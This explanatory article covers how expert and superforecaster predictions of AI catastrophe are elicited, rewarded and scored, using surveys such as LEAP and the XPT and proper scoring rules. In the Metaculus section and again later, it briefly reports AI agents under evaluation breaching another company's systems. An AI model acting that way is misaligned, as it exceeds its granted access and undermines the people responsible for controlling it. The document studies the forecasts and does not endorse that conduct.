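# Incentives and Feedback in Expert Forecasts of AI Risk

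## What experts are asked about AI risk, and how a probability is scored

Expert forecasts of AI risk are probabilities that specialists and experienced forecasters give for harms from artificial intelligence, such as a very damaging AI-assisted cyberattack or the escape of AI systems from human control. Insurers can calculate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so anyone who wants a number has to ask people for their judgement. Most of those who answer earn little or nothing by being right, and many of their forecasts concern events decades away. Both facts affect how far others should rely on the numbers.

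The organisers of such surveys usually recruit domain experts, who know the subject but may have no forecasting record, and superforecasters, who ranked at the top of past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Both groups take part in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has repeated since June 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants gave the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Assuming that such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance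 that it would happen by 2031.

In the same wave, the institute also asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, under different scenarios for AI progress. If progress is slow, so that by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the medians rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelvefold, from a very small base.

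Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how large a disaster would get, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a larger one happened.

A median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it doesn't show how far apart they are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from the uncertainty each expert expressed about their own answer. A median of 10% is therefore a poor guide to what any particular expert thinks.

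Small differences of wording also matter. In Wave 9 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. In its resolution of the question, meaning its ruling on the outcome, the Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not count, because the models were already out and the question covered only initial release. Organisers can also make mistakes about wording. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the institute first reported the answers to an earlier question as a probability, although the question was about what share of panelists would take a given view. The institute later revised the report.

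### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of those responsible for them. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) instead applies the term whenever people can't count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own, whether or not harm results.

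Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) is a real example of a question about misuse. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. From September 2023, forecasters could give the probability that a major attack would use an LLM "in some important way" before 1 January 2025. The question resolved as No on 31 December 2024, and the 132 participants could then compare their forecasts with the outcome.

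Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) is a loss-of-control example that concerns systems outside the AI's designated environment. In November 2025, the combined forecast of 16 people had a median date of 20 November 2028 and gave only a one-in-four chance of a date before 8 April 2027. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On a plain reading of the question, this breach counts and came earlier than the forecasters had thought likely, though a stricter reading would require checking it against the detailed criteria first.

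Questions need such criteria to separate misuse from loss of control, because one incident can involve both a criminal and an AI system that acts against instructions. *AI Warning Signs* includes a question about whether an AI system will copy itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030. The copying counts only if it does not rely on continued human control, so an event can still qualify if a victim clicks on a link, but not if a hacker steers the copying throughout.

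Other questions leave it unclear which events count. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. "Human-caused" could include a laboratory accident as well as an attack. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median expert estimate as 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if LLMs acquire certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

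LEAP's 62% also combines different causes, and it doesn't show how much comes from misuse and how much from loss of control. Its forecasters most often expected the cause to be either errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, with transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation by humans further down.

Questions about AI risk also have to specify the size of the harm, and the thresholds vary a good deal. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he and his co-authors count an AI-enabled terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from some laws on advanced AI. LEAP's threshold for deaths is nearly the same, but its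 threshold for damage is a hundred times higher.

A headline such as "experts expect an AI disaster" means little without the threshold for a disaster, because the choice of threshold can change the forecast a lot. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and its median forecast in January 2025 was 75%. For a version with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, Metaculus users gave 40%. The two figures may date from different months, so some of the gap could reflect a change in users' views.

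### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. In an example from the notebook page *Proper Scoring Rules*, a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance of snow on each of a hundred days, and it snows on about ninety of them. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

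The following table shows three invented forecasters who each gave probabilities for the same twenty events. Eight of the events happened, one in the first group of ten and seven in the second. The last column gives the Brier score, explained below, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | First ten events (1 happened) | Second ten events (7 happened) | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Average Brier score |
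|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% each | 40% each | Yes | No | 0.240 |
| B | 10% each | 70% each | Yes | Yes | 0.150 |
| C | 40% each | 90% each | No, too high | Yes | 0.215 |

Forecaster A said 40% every time, and 40% of the events happened, so her calibration is perfect. But she knew only how common the events were. *Probabilistic Metrics and Proper Scoring Rules* describes this kind of forecast, which always repeats the overall rate, as perfectly calibrated but useless. C sorted the events into the same two groups as B but gave both groups probabilities that were too high. A reader who knew C did this could correct for it, but turning A's forecasts into B's would require knowing more about the events.

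The average Brier score separates into parts that correspond to these qualities:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and for these twenty it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A stays at that figure. B's discrimination takes 0.09 off it. C earns the same 0.09 and then loses 0.065 through miscalibration. (Statisticians often call the discrimination term "resolution", which invites confusion with the ruling on a question.)

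Discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't, usually weakens as the event lies further off. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is a real advantage, but it covers a period of months, and LEAP's catastrophe question runs to 2100.

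### The Brier score and the log score

Let q be the probability that a forecaster reports, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (q − x)², the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. It is never above zero, and higher is better. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces such rules to work by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

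Take a forecaster who reports LEAP's median of 62% for a major harm event by 2050.

- If the event happens, her Brier score is (0.62 − 1)² = 0.144 and her log score is ln 0.62 = −0.478.
- If it does not happen, her Brier score is 0.62² = 0.384 and her log score is ln 0.38 = −0.968.

Had she said 50%, she would have received a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693 whether or not the event happened. Her forecast of 62% scores better than that if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a log score of minus infinity, and her average log score stays at minus infinity however well she forecasts afterward.

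Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose she believes the probability is p and reports q. Her expected score is

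p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on her report. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 62% and reports 80%, she adds 0.18², or about 0.032, to her expected penalty.

The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero at q = p and negative when q is above p, so the honest report again maximizes the expected score.

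Some plausible scoring rules reward exaggeration. One example is a rule that pays a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened. If she believes an event is 62% likely and says so, her expected payment is 0.62 × 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 0.53 of the maximum. If she says 100%, it rises to 0.62.

The proofs show that a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report her honest belief, but not that the belief is accurate. The result also depends on her reward following her score, and Witkowski and colleagues point out that such payments are rare outside experimental laboratories. Most forecasting contests reward only those at the top of the ranking, which can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate even under a proper rule.

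### What a single outcome can show

Suppose 2050 ends and no AI-driven event has killed 50 people or done $100 billion of damage. This doesn't show that the expert who said 62% was mistaken, because she gave a 38% chance to this outcome. One outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, and careful forecasters hardly ever give either. Calibration can only be judged over a set of forecasts, because the observed frequency for a single forecast is always 0 or 1.

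One outcome is still weak evidence about which of two forecasts is better. The superforecasters gave the harm event a 70% probability, and the public gave it 35%. If it happens, the odds in favour of the superforecasters double. If it does not, the odds shift towards the public by a factor of 65/30, or about 2.2. If 70% were the right probability for each of a series of independent questions, and the rival forecast were always 35%, it would take about eighteen questions on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the 70% forecast. For rare events, scores separate good forecasters from bad even more slowly.

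*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as humans across the board, is a single event that has not occurred, so nobody can grade forecasters on having predicted it. A good record on short, well-specified questions helps only if the skill carries over to forecasting AGI, and good calibration in one field does not guarantee good calibration in another.

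### Reward and feedback

Reward is what a forecaster gains from accuracy, such as money, a place on a leaderboard or a reputation among colleagues. Feedback is what she learns about her forecasts and when she learns it. The feedback delay is the time between making a forecast and learning whether it was right. This delay was at most fifteen months for the Metaculus cyberattack question, but it could be 24 years for LEAP's harm event and more than 70 years for a catastrophe by 2100.

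These delays are uneven because a question such as "will this happen before 2050?" can resolve as Yes on any day, but as No only at the deadline. A forecaster who gave a low probability must wait the full term to be proved right. Forecasters may get no feedback at all on forecasts that depend on a scenario. If AI progress turns out to be rapid, the 2% that experts gave on the assumption of slow progress can never be scored.

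Forecasters often get reward and feedback together. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest whose questions resolve within months, human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to the Hindustan Times. But forecasters can also get feedback without reward. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to predict a year's AI developments and reports on the previous round, in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care. Participants could learn the same about their own forecasts without being paid.

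Forecasters can also be rewarded long before the outcome is known. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with questions that reached decades ahead. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The organisers could assess both during the tournament, without knowing whether anyone's estimate of the risk was right.

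## What forecasters are paid for, and when they learn the outcome

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT's recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, called for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Pay would range from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on how engaged and how accurate a participant was. For someone who worked only the minimum hours, that comes to about $42 to $56 an hour at the bottom of the range and more than $200 at the top. Ten people who filled in the application form would also receive $2,000 each, with better odds for those who answered certain forecasting questions accurately.

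The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's post, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives those two figures the other way round, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk. The experts came from several fields, because the tournament also covered nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Only about 30 answered the AI questions as AI experts.

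About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures come from a passage of the tournament report that a reader quotes below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruists try to direct money and effort to where they will do the most good, and many of them see AI as a serious threat.

Over four stages, participants first forecast alone and later worked in mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, where they could revise their forecasts after reading other people's reasons. Each team also wrote a joint rationale setting out its members' main arguments. One participant recalled that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and often took more than a week to reply, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. Teammates' comments were the main feedback during the tournament, since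 even the short-run questions ran to 2024.

Besides the bonuses for persuasive rationales and for predicting other people's forecasts, the organisers rewarded accuracy on short-run questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives the examples of a small pandemic and a limited nuclear exchange, either of which could lead to something worse. On questions about years after 2030, the organisers scored forecasters by how closely they predicted the answers of the superforecasters and the experts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Under this design, nobody's pay depended on what happens to humanity by 2100. The recruitment notice doesn't give the split between these rewards.

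The effect of the money is hard to judge. One participant wrote that they kept going partly for the money and partly because they felt committed and believed in forecasting. Another lost motivation because everything took longer than expected, including one pandemic forecast that took around 90 minutes. A commenter on the announcement gives the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. They guess that experts who join such an unusual project are more open than most to unorthodox ideas, and so more likely to believe in an AI catastrophe. If that is right, the experts' forecasts partly reflect who was willing to take part.

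Hadshar reports the following medians. As in LEAP's question, "catastrophe" means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and "extinction" means that AI reduces the population to below 5,000.

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
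| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the AI experts' median is nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Most of this disagreement seems to have been about what AGI would do rather than when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the gap narrowed only from a factor of about nine to a factor of six. The comparison is rough because only about 20 AI experts answered and the later question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction.

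### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel that receives a survey of five or six questions roughly every month. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Another 60 participants were superforecasters, and about 1,400 were members of the public.

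The experts are fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people the institute tried to recruit. Of the experts, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18%. The institute gives some answers more weight to correct for these differences, and Murphy and colleagues found that this barely changed the main results. Weighting can't correct for differences the institute didn't measure, such as how worried people already were about AI when they accepted.

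Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. With twelve surveys expected in a typical year, experts receive $166.67 per survey and superforecasters $83.33. The median expert took 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster took 90, so experts earned about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56. Both hourly rates are probably too high, because the survey timer stops whenever a participant leaves the page to look something up.

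These fees do not depend on accuracy. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts, using the Brier score for probabilities and similar proper scoring rules for other kinds of answer, and for the best rationales in each survey. Human judges and language models assess the rationales against criteria that the institute keeps secret so that participants can't tailor their rationales to them.

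Murphy and colleagues don't disclose the size of any prize, so it is hard to judge how strong the incentive is. A $100 prize would add little to a $2,000 fee, while a $10,000 prize might change how people work, though not necessarily for the better if only the top-ranked forecasters could win it. The fees are clearly a large expense. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to set up the institute's panel of AI experts. If all 339 experts completed every survey, their fees alone would total $678,000 a year.

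LEAP participants can compare their answers with everyone else's when the institute publishes a survey's results. As questions resolve, they can also see how accurate they were relative to the others. The earliest questions ran only to the end of 2025, about six months after the panel began, and the institute plans to keep going for at least three years, so a regular participant should see several batches of results.

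Some of those results will be the panelists' opinions. The institute resolves questions with published data where it can, and otherwise asks the panelists for their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. One question, on whether AI progress by 2030 has been slow, moderate or rapid, depends on what the panelists say in 2030. A forecaster who does badly on it may have misjudged her colleagues' opinions rather than AI progress.

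### Surveys with no reward for accuracy

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of AI risk with a quite different design, run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

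For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take sensible and affordable precautions. A month later, the experts saw everyone's written comments and charts of the ratings, and could change their own answers.

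The methods section mentions no payment, and the acknowledgements thank experts for giving their time. Many of the experts were rewarded with authorship, however, whatever numbers they gave. Others are named in the acknowledgements, and some chose to stay anonymous. Ratings were anonymous even for the named experts, so readers can't tell who gave a catastrophe 2% and who gave it 40%. This protects people with unpopular views, but it also means that nobody's reputation will suffer if their ratings prove badly wrong.

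The ratings would be hard to score in 2030. The study's "catastrophic" level covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harms such as the collapse of democracy around the world, and people could argue for years about whether a harm of that last kind had occurred. A loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between the "severe" and "catastrophic" levels. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and that description fits the study's design.

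The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, with results appearing in 2018, 2022 and 2024. Its questions include when AI will reach certain milestones, over periods of 10, 20 and 50 years. According to Murphy and colleagues, respondents to the 2018 and 2024 surveys were paid for taking part, regardless of their accuracy. They give no amounts. They point out that a busy respondent with nothing to gain from accuracy may use a survey to express her preferences about AI instead of her beliefs.

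### Contests with quick results

Most people on Metaculus forecast under a username, and nobody receives a fee for taking part. Forecasters earn points for accuracy, and in the Metaculus Cup those points decide their share of the prize money. They learn the outcome when each question resolves. While a question is open, they can see how unusual their own view is by comparing it with other users' combined forecast.

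RAND, a policy research organisation, has tried a similar approach with its own staff. In *Forecasting Best Practices*, two participants describe a small tournament run by RAND's forecasting initiative. Joseph Matveyenko had the best accuracy score from May to September, and Chris Adams wrote the best rationale in September. RAND published their names and an interview with them, which is recognition that matters within an organisation. It is unclear from the interview whether anyone received money.

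Both men describe learning from results and from colleagues within weeks. Matveyenko had used a few recent months of data as his starting point for some questions until other forecasters told him this was not a proper historical average. Adams found he had sometimes held the right view with too little confidence, which hurt his Brier score. He updated his forecasts every other Friday. The questions they mention concern measles cases, wildfires, polls and the Space Force budget, all of which produce new figures regularly. Neither describes a question about AI risk. Adams thinks questions about extremely unlikely events have little practical use. He would rather forecast how many drones people will register than whether there will be a drone strike.

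The table sets out the arrangements side by side.

| Exercise | Who takes part | Pay for taking part | Reward for accuracy or argument | Names | What forecasters learn, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | $2,000 to $10,000, which also depends on accuracy | Short-run accuracy, predicting other forecasters, persuasive rationales; split undisclosed | Mostly usernames within teams | Teammates' views during the tournament; first outcomes by 2024 or 2025 |
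| LEAP, since 2025 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public | $166.67, $83.33 and $8 a survey respectively | Prizes for accuracy and rationales; amounts undisclosed | Paper describes experts by field and employer | Others' forecasts when results appear; own accuracy as questions resolve |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 experts | None mentioned | None mentioned | Many named as authors; ratings anonymous | Others' ratings after about a month |
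| AI Impacts surveys | Authors at leading AI conferences | Yes; Murphy and colleagues give no amount | None | Not stated | Overall results on publication |
| Metaculus | Anyone | None | Points; $5,000 shared in the Metaculus Cup | Mostly usernames | Own score when each question resolves |
| RAND tournament | RAND staff | Undisclosed | Recognition for accuracy and rationales; any cash undisclosed | Winners named | Own score as questions resolve, often within months |

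### From months to never

How long a forecaster waits to learn the outcome depends more on the question than on the exercise. The same XPT participant could answer questions about both 2024 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, nearly three years after the forecasts, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute also plans to check the forecasts for 2030 and 2050.

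| Question | Longest wait for the outcome |
|---|---|
| An AI system's best score on a benchmark by the end of the year | A few months |
| Next year's reported losses from cybercrime | A year or somewhat more |
| A major cyberattack using a language model before 2025 (Metaculus) | 15 months |
| The XPT's near-term questions | About 3 years |
| Harm from each of 24 AI risks (Delphi study) | 5 years |
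| AI catastrophe by 2030 (XPT) | 8 years |
| An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 (LEAP) | 24 years |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 (XPT) | 78 years |
| Human extinction, if it happens | Never |

The questions at the top of the table resolve quickly because someone already collects the figures, but their answers are less informative about catastrophe. A model can get a high score on a mathematics benchmark without being dangerous. Reported cybercrime losses are closer to the harm that people worry about, and an official count usually appears some months after the year ends. But that count includes crimes committed without AI and omits unreported losses. Forecasting the total well shows that someone understands cybercrime, but perhaps not that she understands what AI adds to it.

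Even a known outcome may provide very little information about whose forecast was better. For AI catastrophe by 2030, the XPT's AI experts gave a median of 0.35% and its superforecasters 0.01%, a 35-fold difference. If no catastrophe happens by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the experts 99.65%, so the odds would shift towards the superforecasters by only about a third of one per cent. No catastrophe by 2100 would shift them by about 11%. A catastrophe would count heavily in the experts' favour.

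Long delays may also change the forecasts themselves. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the XPT participants who were most convinced of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassing feedback is lower. The pattern could also reflect beliefs about timing, since someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive around 2060 would give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. But that would not explain why those participants also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

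Extinction is a special case because forecasts of it can be checked only if humanity survives. The low forecasts would then score better, although a forecaster who was 40 during the XPT would be 118 by 2100. If humanity dies out, nobody can pay or congratulate the people who gave high forecasts. Astral Codex Ten raises the worry that this imbalance might bias superforecasters downwards, since they are used to contests with winners, while experts might have their reputations in mind.

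A proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability p, reports q, and will have to pay a Brier penalty only if people survive to collect it. Her expected penalty is

(1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = 0, whatever she believes (unless she is certain of extinction). A forecaster who privately thought extinction had a 50% chance would still do best to report 0%. That is a good reason for the XPT's organisers to have tied most of the money to short-run events, persuasive arguments and predictions of what other forecasters would say.

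## The case that no track record can vouch for these estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They accept such forecasts as academic research and as a help to companies making private decisions. They object when a government limits people's freedom because a forecaster has put the risk at 10%, for example by restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download. They think the people who lose out from such a rule deserve an explanation beyond the number itself.

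Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. She can point to similar past events, reason from a theory they both trust, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. A record of accurate forecasts would be a good reason to trust her judgement. They argue that for extinction from AI, she has no similar events, no such theory and no relevant record.

### No similar events and no theory

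Forecasters call a set of similar past events a reference class. For car insurance, it might be all the drivers in one city. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing different drivers might change the estimated risk by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever left it, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations or at countries withdrawing from treaties. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely people are to build an AI far more capable than themselves, or to lose control of it.

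Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe either, but scientists can estimate the probability. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer with size, and they can extend that relationship to sizes nobody has observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

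There have been small AI incidents, such as the breach of Hugging Face in 2026. But nobody knows how the frequency of such incidents falls with their severity, and the relationship could change whenever AI systems improve or companies tighten their security. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applies something similar to the asteroid method to a much narrower problem. Developers may test an AI system on thousands or millions of inputs before its users send it billions, so they have to estimate how often rare failures will happen from the less rare ones they observe. For all eleven language models in the study, this method underestimated how likely a model was to begin its response to a toxic prompt with an offensive word. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, worry mainly about forecasts that are too high. The method can also go badly wrong if the test inputs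 lack some rare kind of input that users later send. Fine-tuning models to fail more predictably reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60, though only in two small artificial settings.

Theory doesn't help much either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't bear on whether people would lose control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI up to human extinction, likewise states that there is no standard method for calculating the probability.

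A reader commenting below the essay adds that it is unclear what the probability assumes. The risk from an asteroid has a clear meaning if nobody does anything about it. AI has no obvious "do nothing" case to estimate, because it would not exist without human activity, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want that.

That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the XPT, the middle half of AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability between 0.25% and 12%. Among superforecasters, the 75th percentile was 1%, and the 25th was too close to zero to read off the graph. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 241 language models' answers to a similar question with those from a survey of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. The models' median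 was 10%, and their middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree much more than the researchers do, but they probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

Averaging people's answers may not help. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts make very large errors so often that their average may never converge as more experts join. The XPT reported medians, which a few extreme answers can't move much, but a median is still wrong if most forecasters share the same bias.

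Even a forecaster with a detailed model would have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out why this matters most for tiny probabilities. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the argument's own figure. This is a good reason to distrust very low estimates of AI risk as well as high ones. But no model can supply the 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who properly corrects for possible flaws will end up with a guess.

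### F and G

People often trust forecasters whose earlier guesses were good, and in geopolitics they have reason to. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and describe growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because the two subjects have too little in common. Experts without any record offer even less to go on, and Saeri and colleagues warn that their own panel may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

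Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about tail risks, which are very unlikely events that would do very great harm. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better track record. She may have earned that record on everyday questions while overestimating every rare event by a factor of thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no scoring rule adequately penalises such overestimates, and they illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G.

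Two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a true probability of one in a million, so F is the better forecaster by construction. Narayanan and Kapoor find that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's bias.

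The reasoning is in a footnote and is easy to check. Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's expected advantage averages about ε/4 under the log score and ε²/3 under the Brier score. (The footnote gives the powers of ε but not the constants.) Spread over all the questions, F's advantage d is

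- log score: d = ε²/4 = 0.000025
- Brier score: d = ε³/3 = 0.00000033

Luck affects the scores far more than this. The variance v of a single score is 0.25 for the log score and about 0.039 for the Brier score, where the footnote uses 0.1 for both. If F and G each answer N questions, and their questions are different, the gap between their average scores has a standard deviation of √(2v/N). Using the normal distribution as an approximation, F has a 95% chance of coming out ahead when d is 1.645 times that standard deviation, so

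N = 2v(1.645/d)².

This gives about 2.2 billion questions for the log score and 1.9 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's Brier figure is about right. Their log figure is too low by a factor of about twenty, and correcting it would, if anything, help their case.

But this calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, which greatly affects the result. In tournaments, everyone usually answers the same questions. F and G then give identical answers on every event with a probability of 1% or more, so the luck on those questions cancels out. The variance of the gap between their scores on a single question falls to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the log score and 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ for the Brier score, and these figures replace 2v in the formula.

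| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F outscores G | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| F and G answer different questions | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| F and G answer the same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Of these, events with a probability below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

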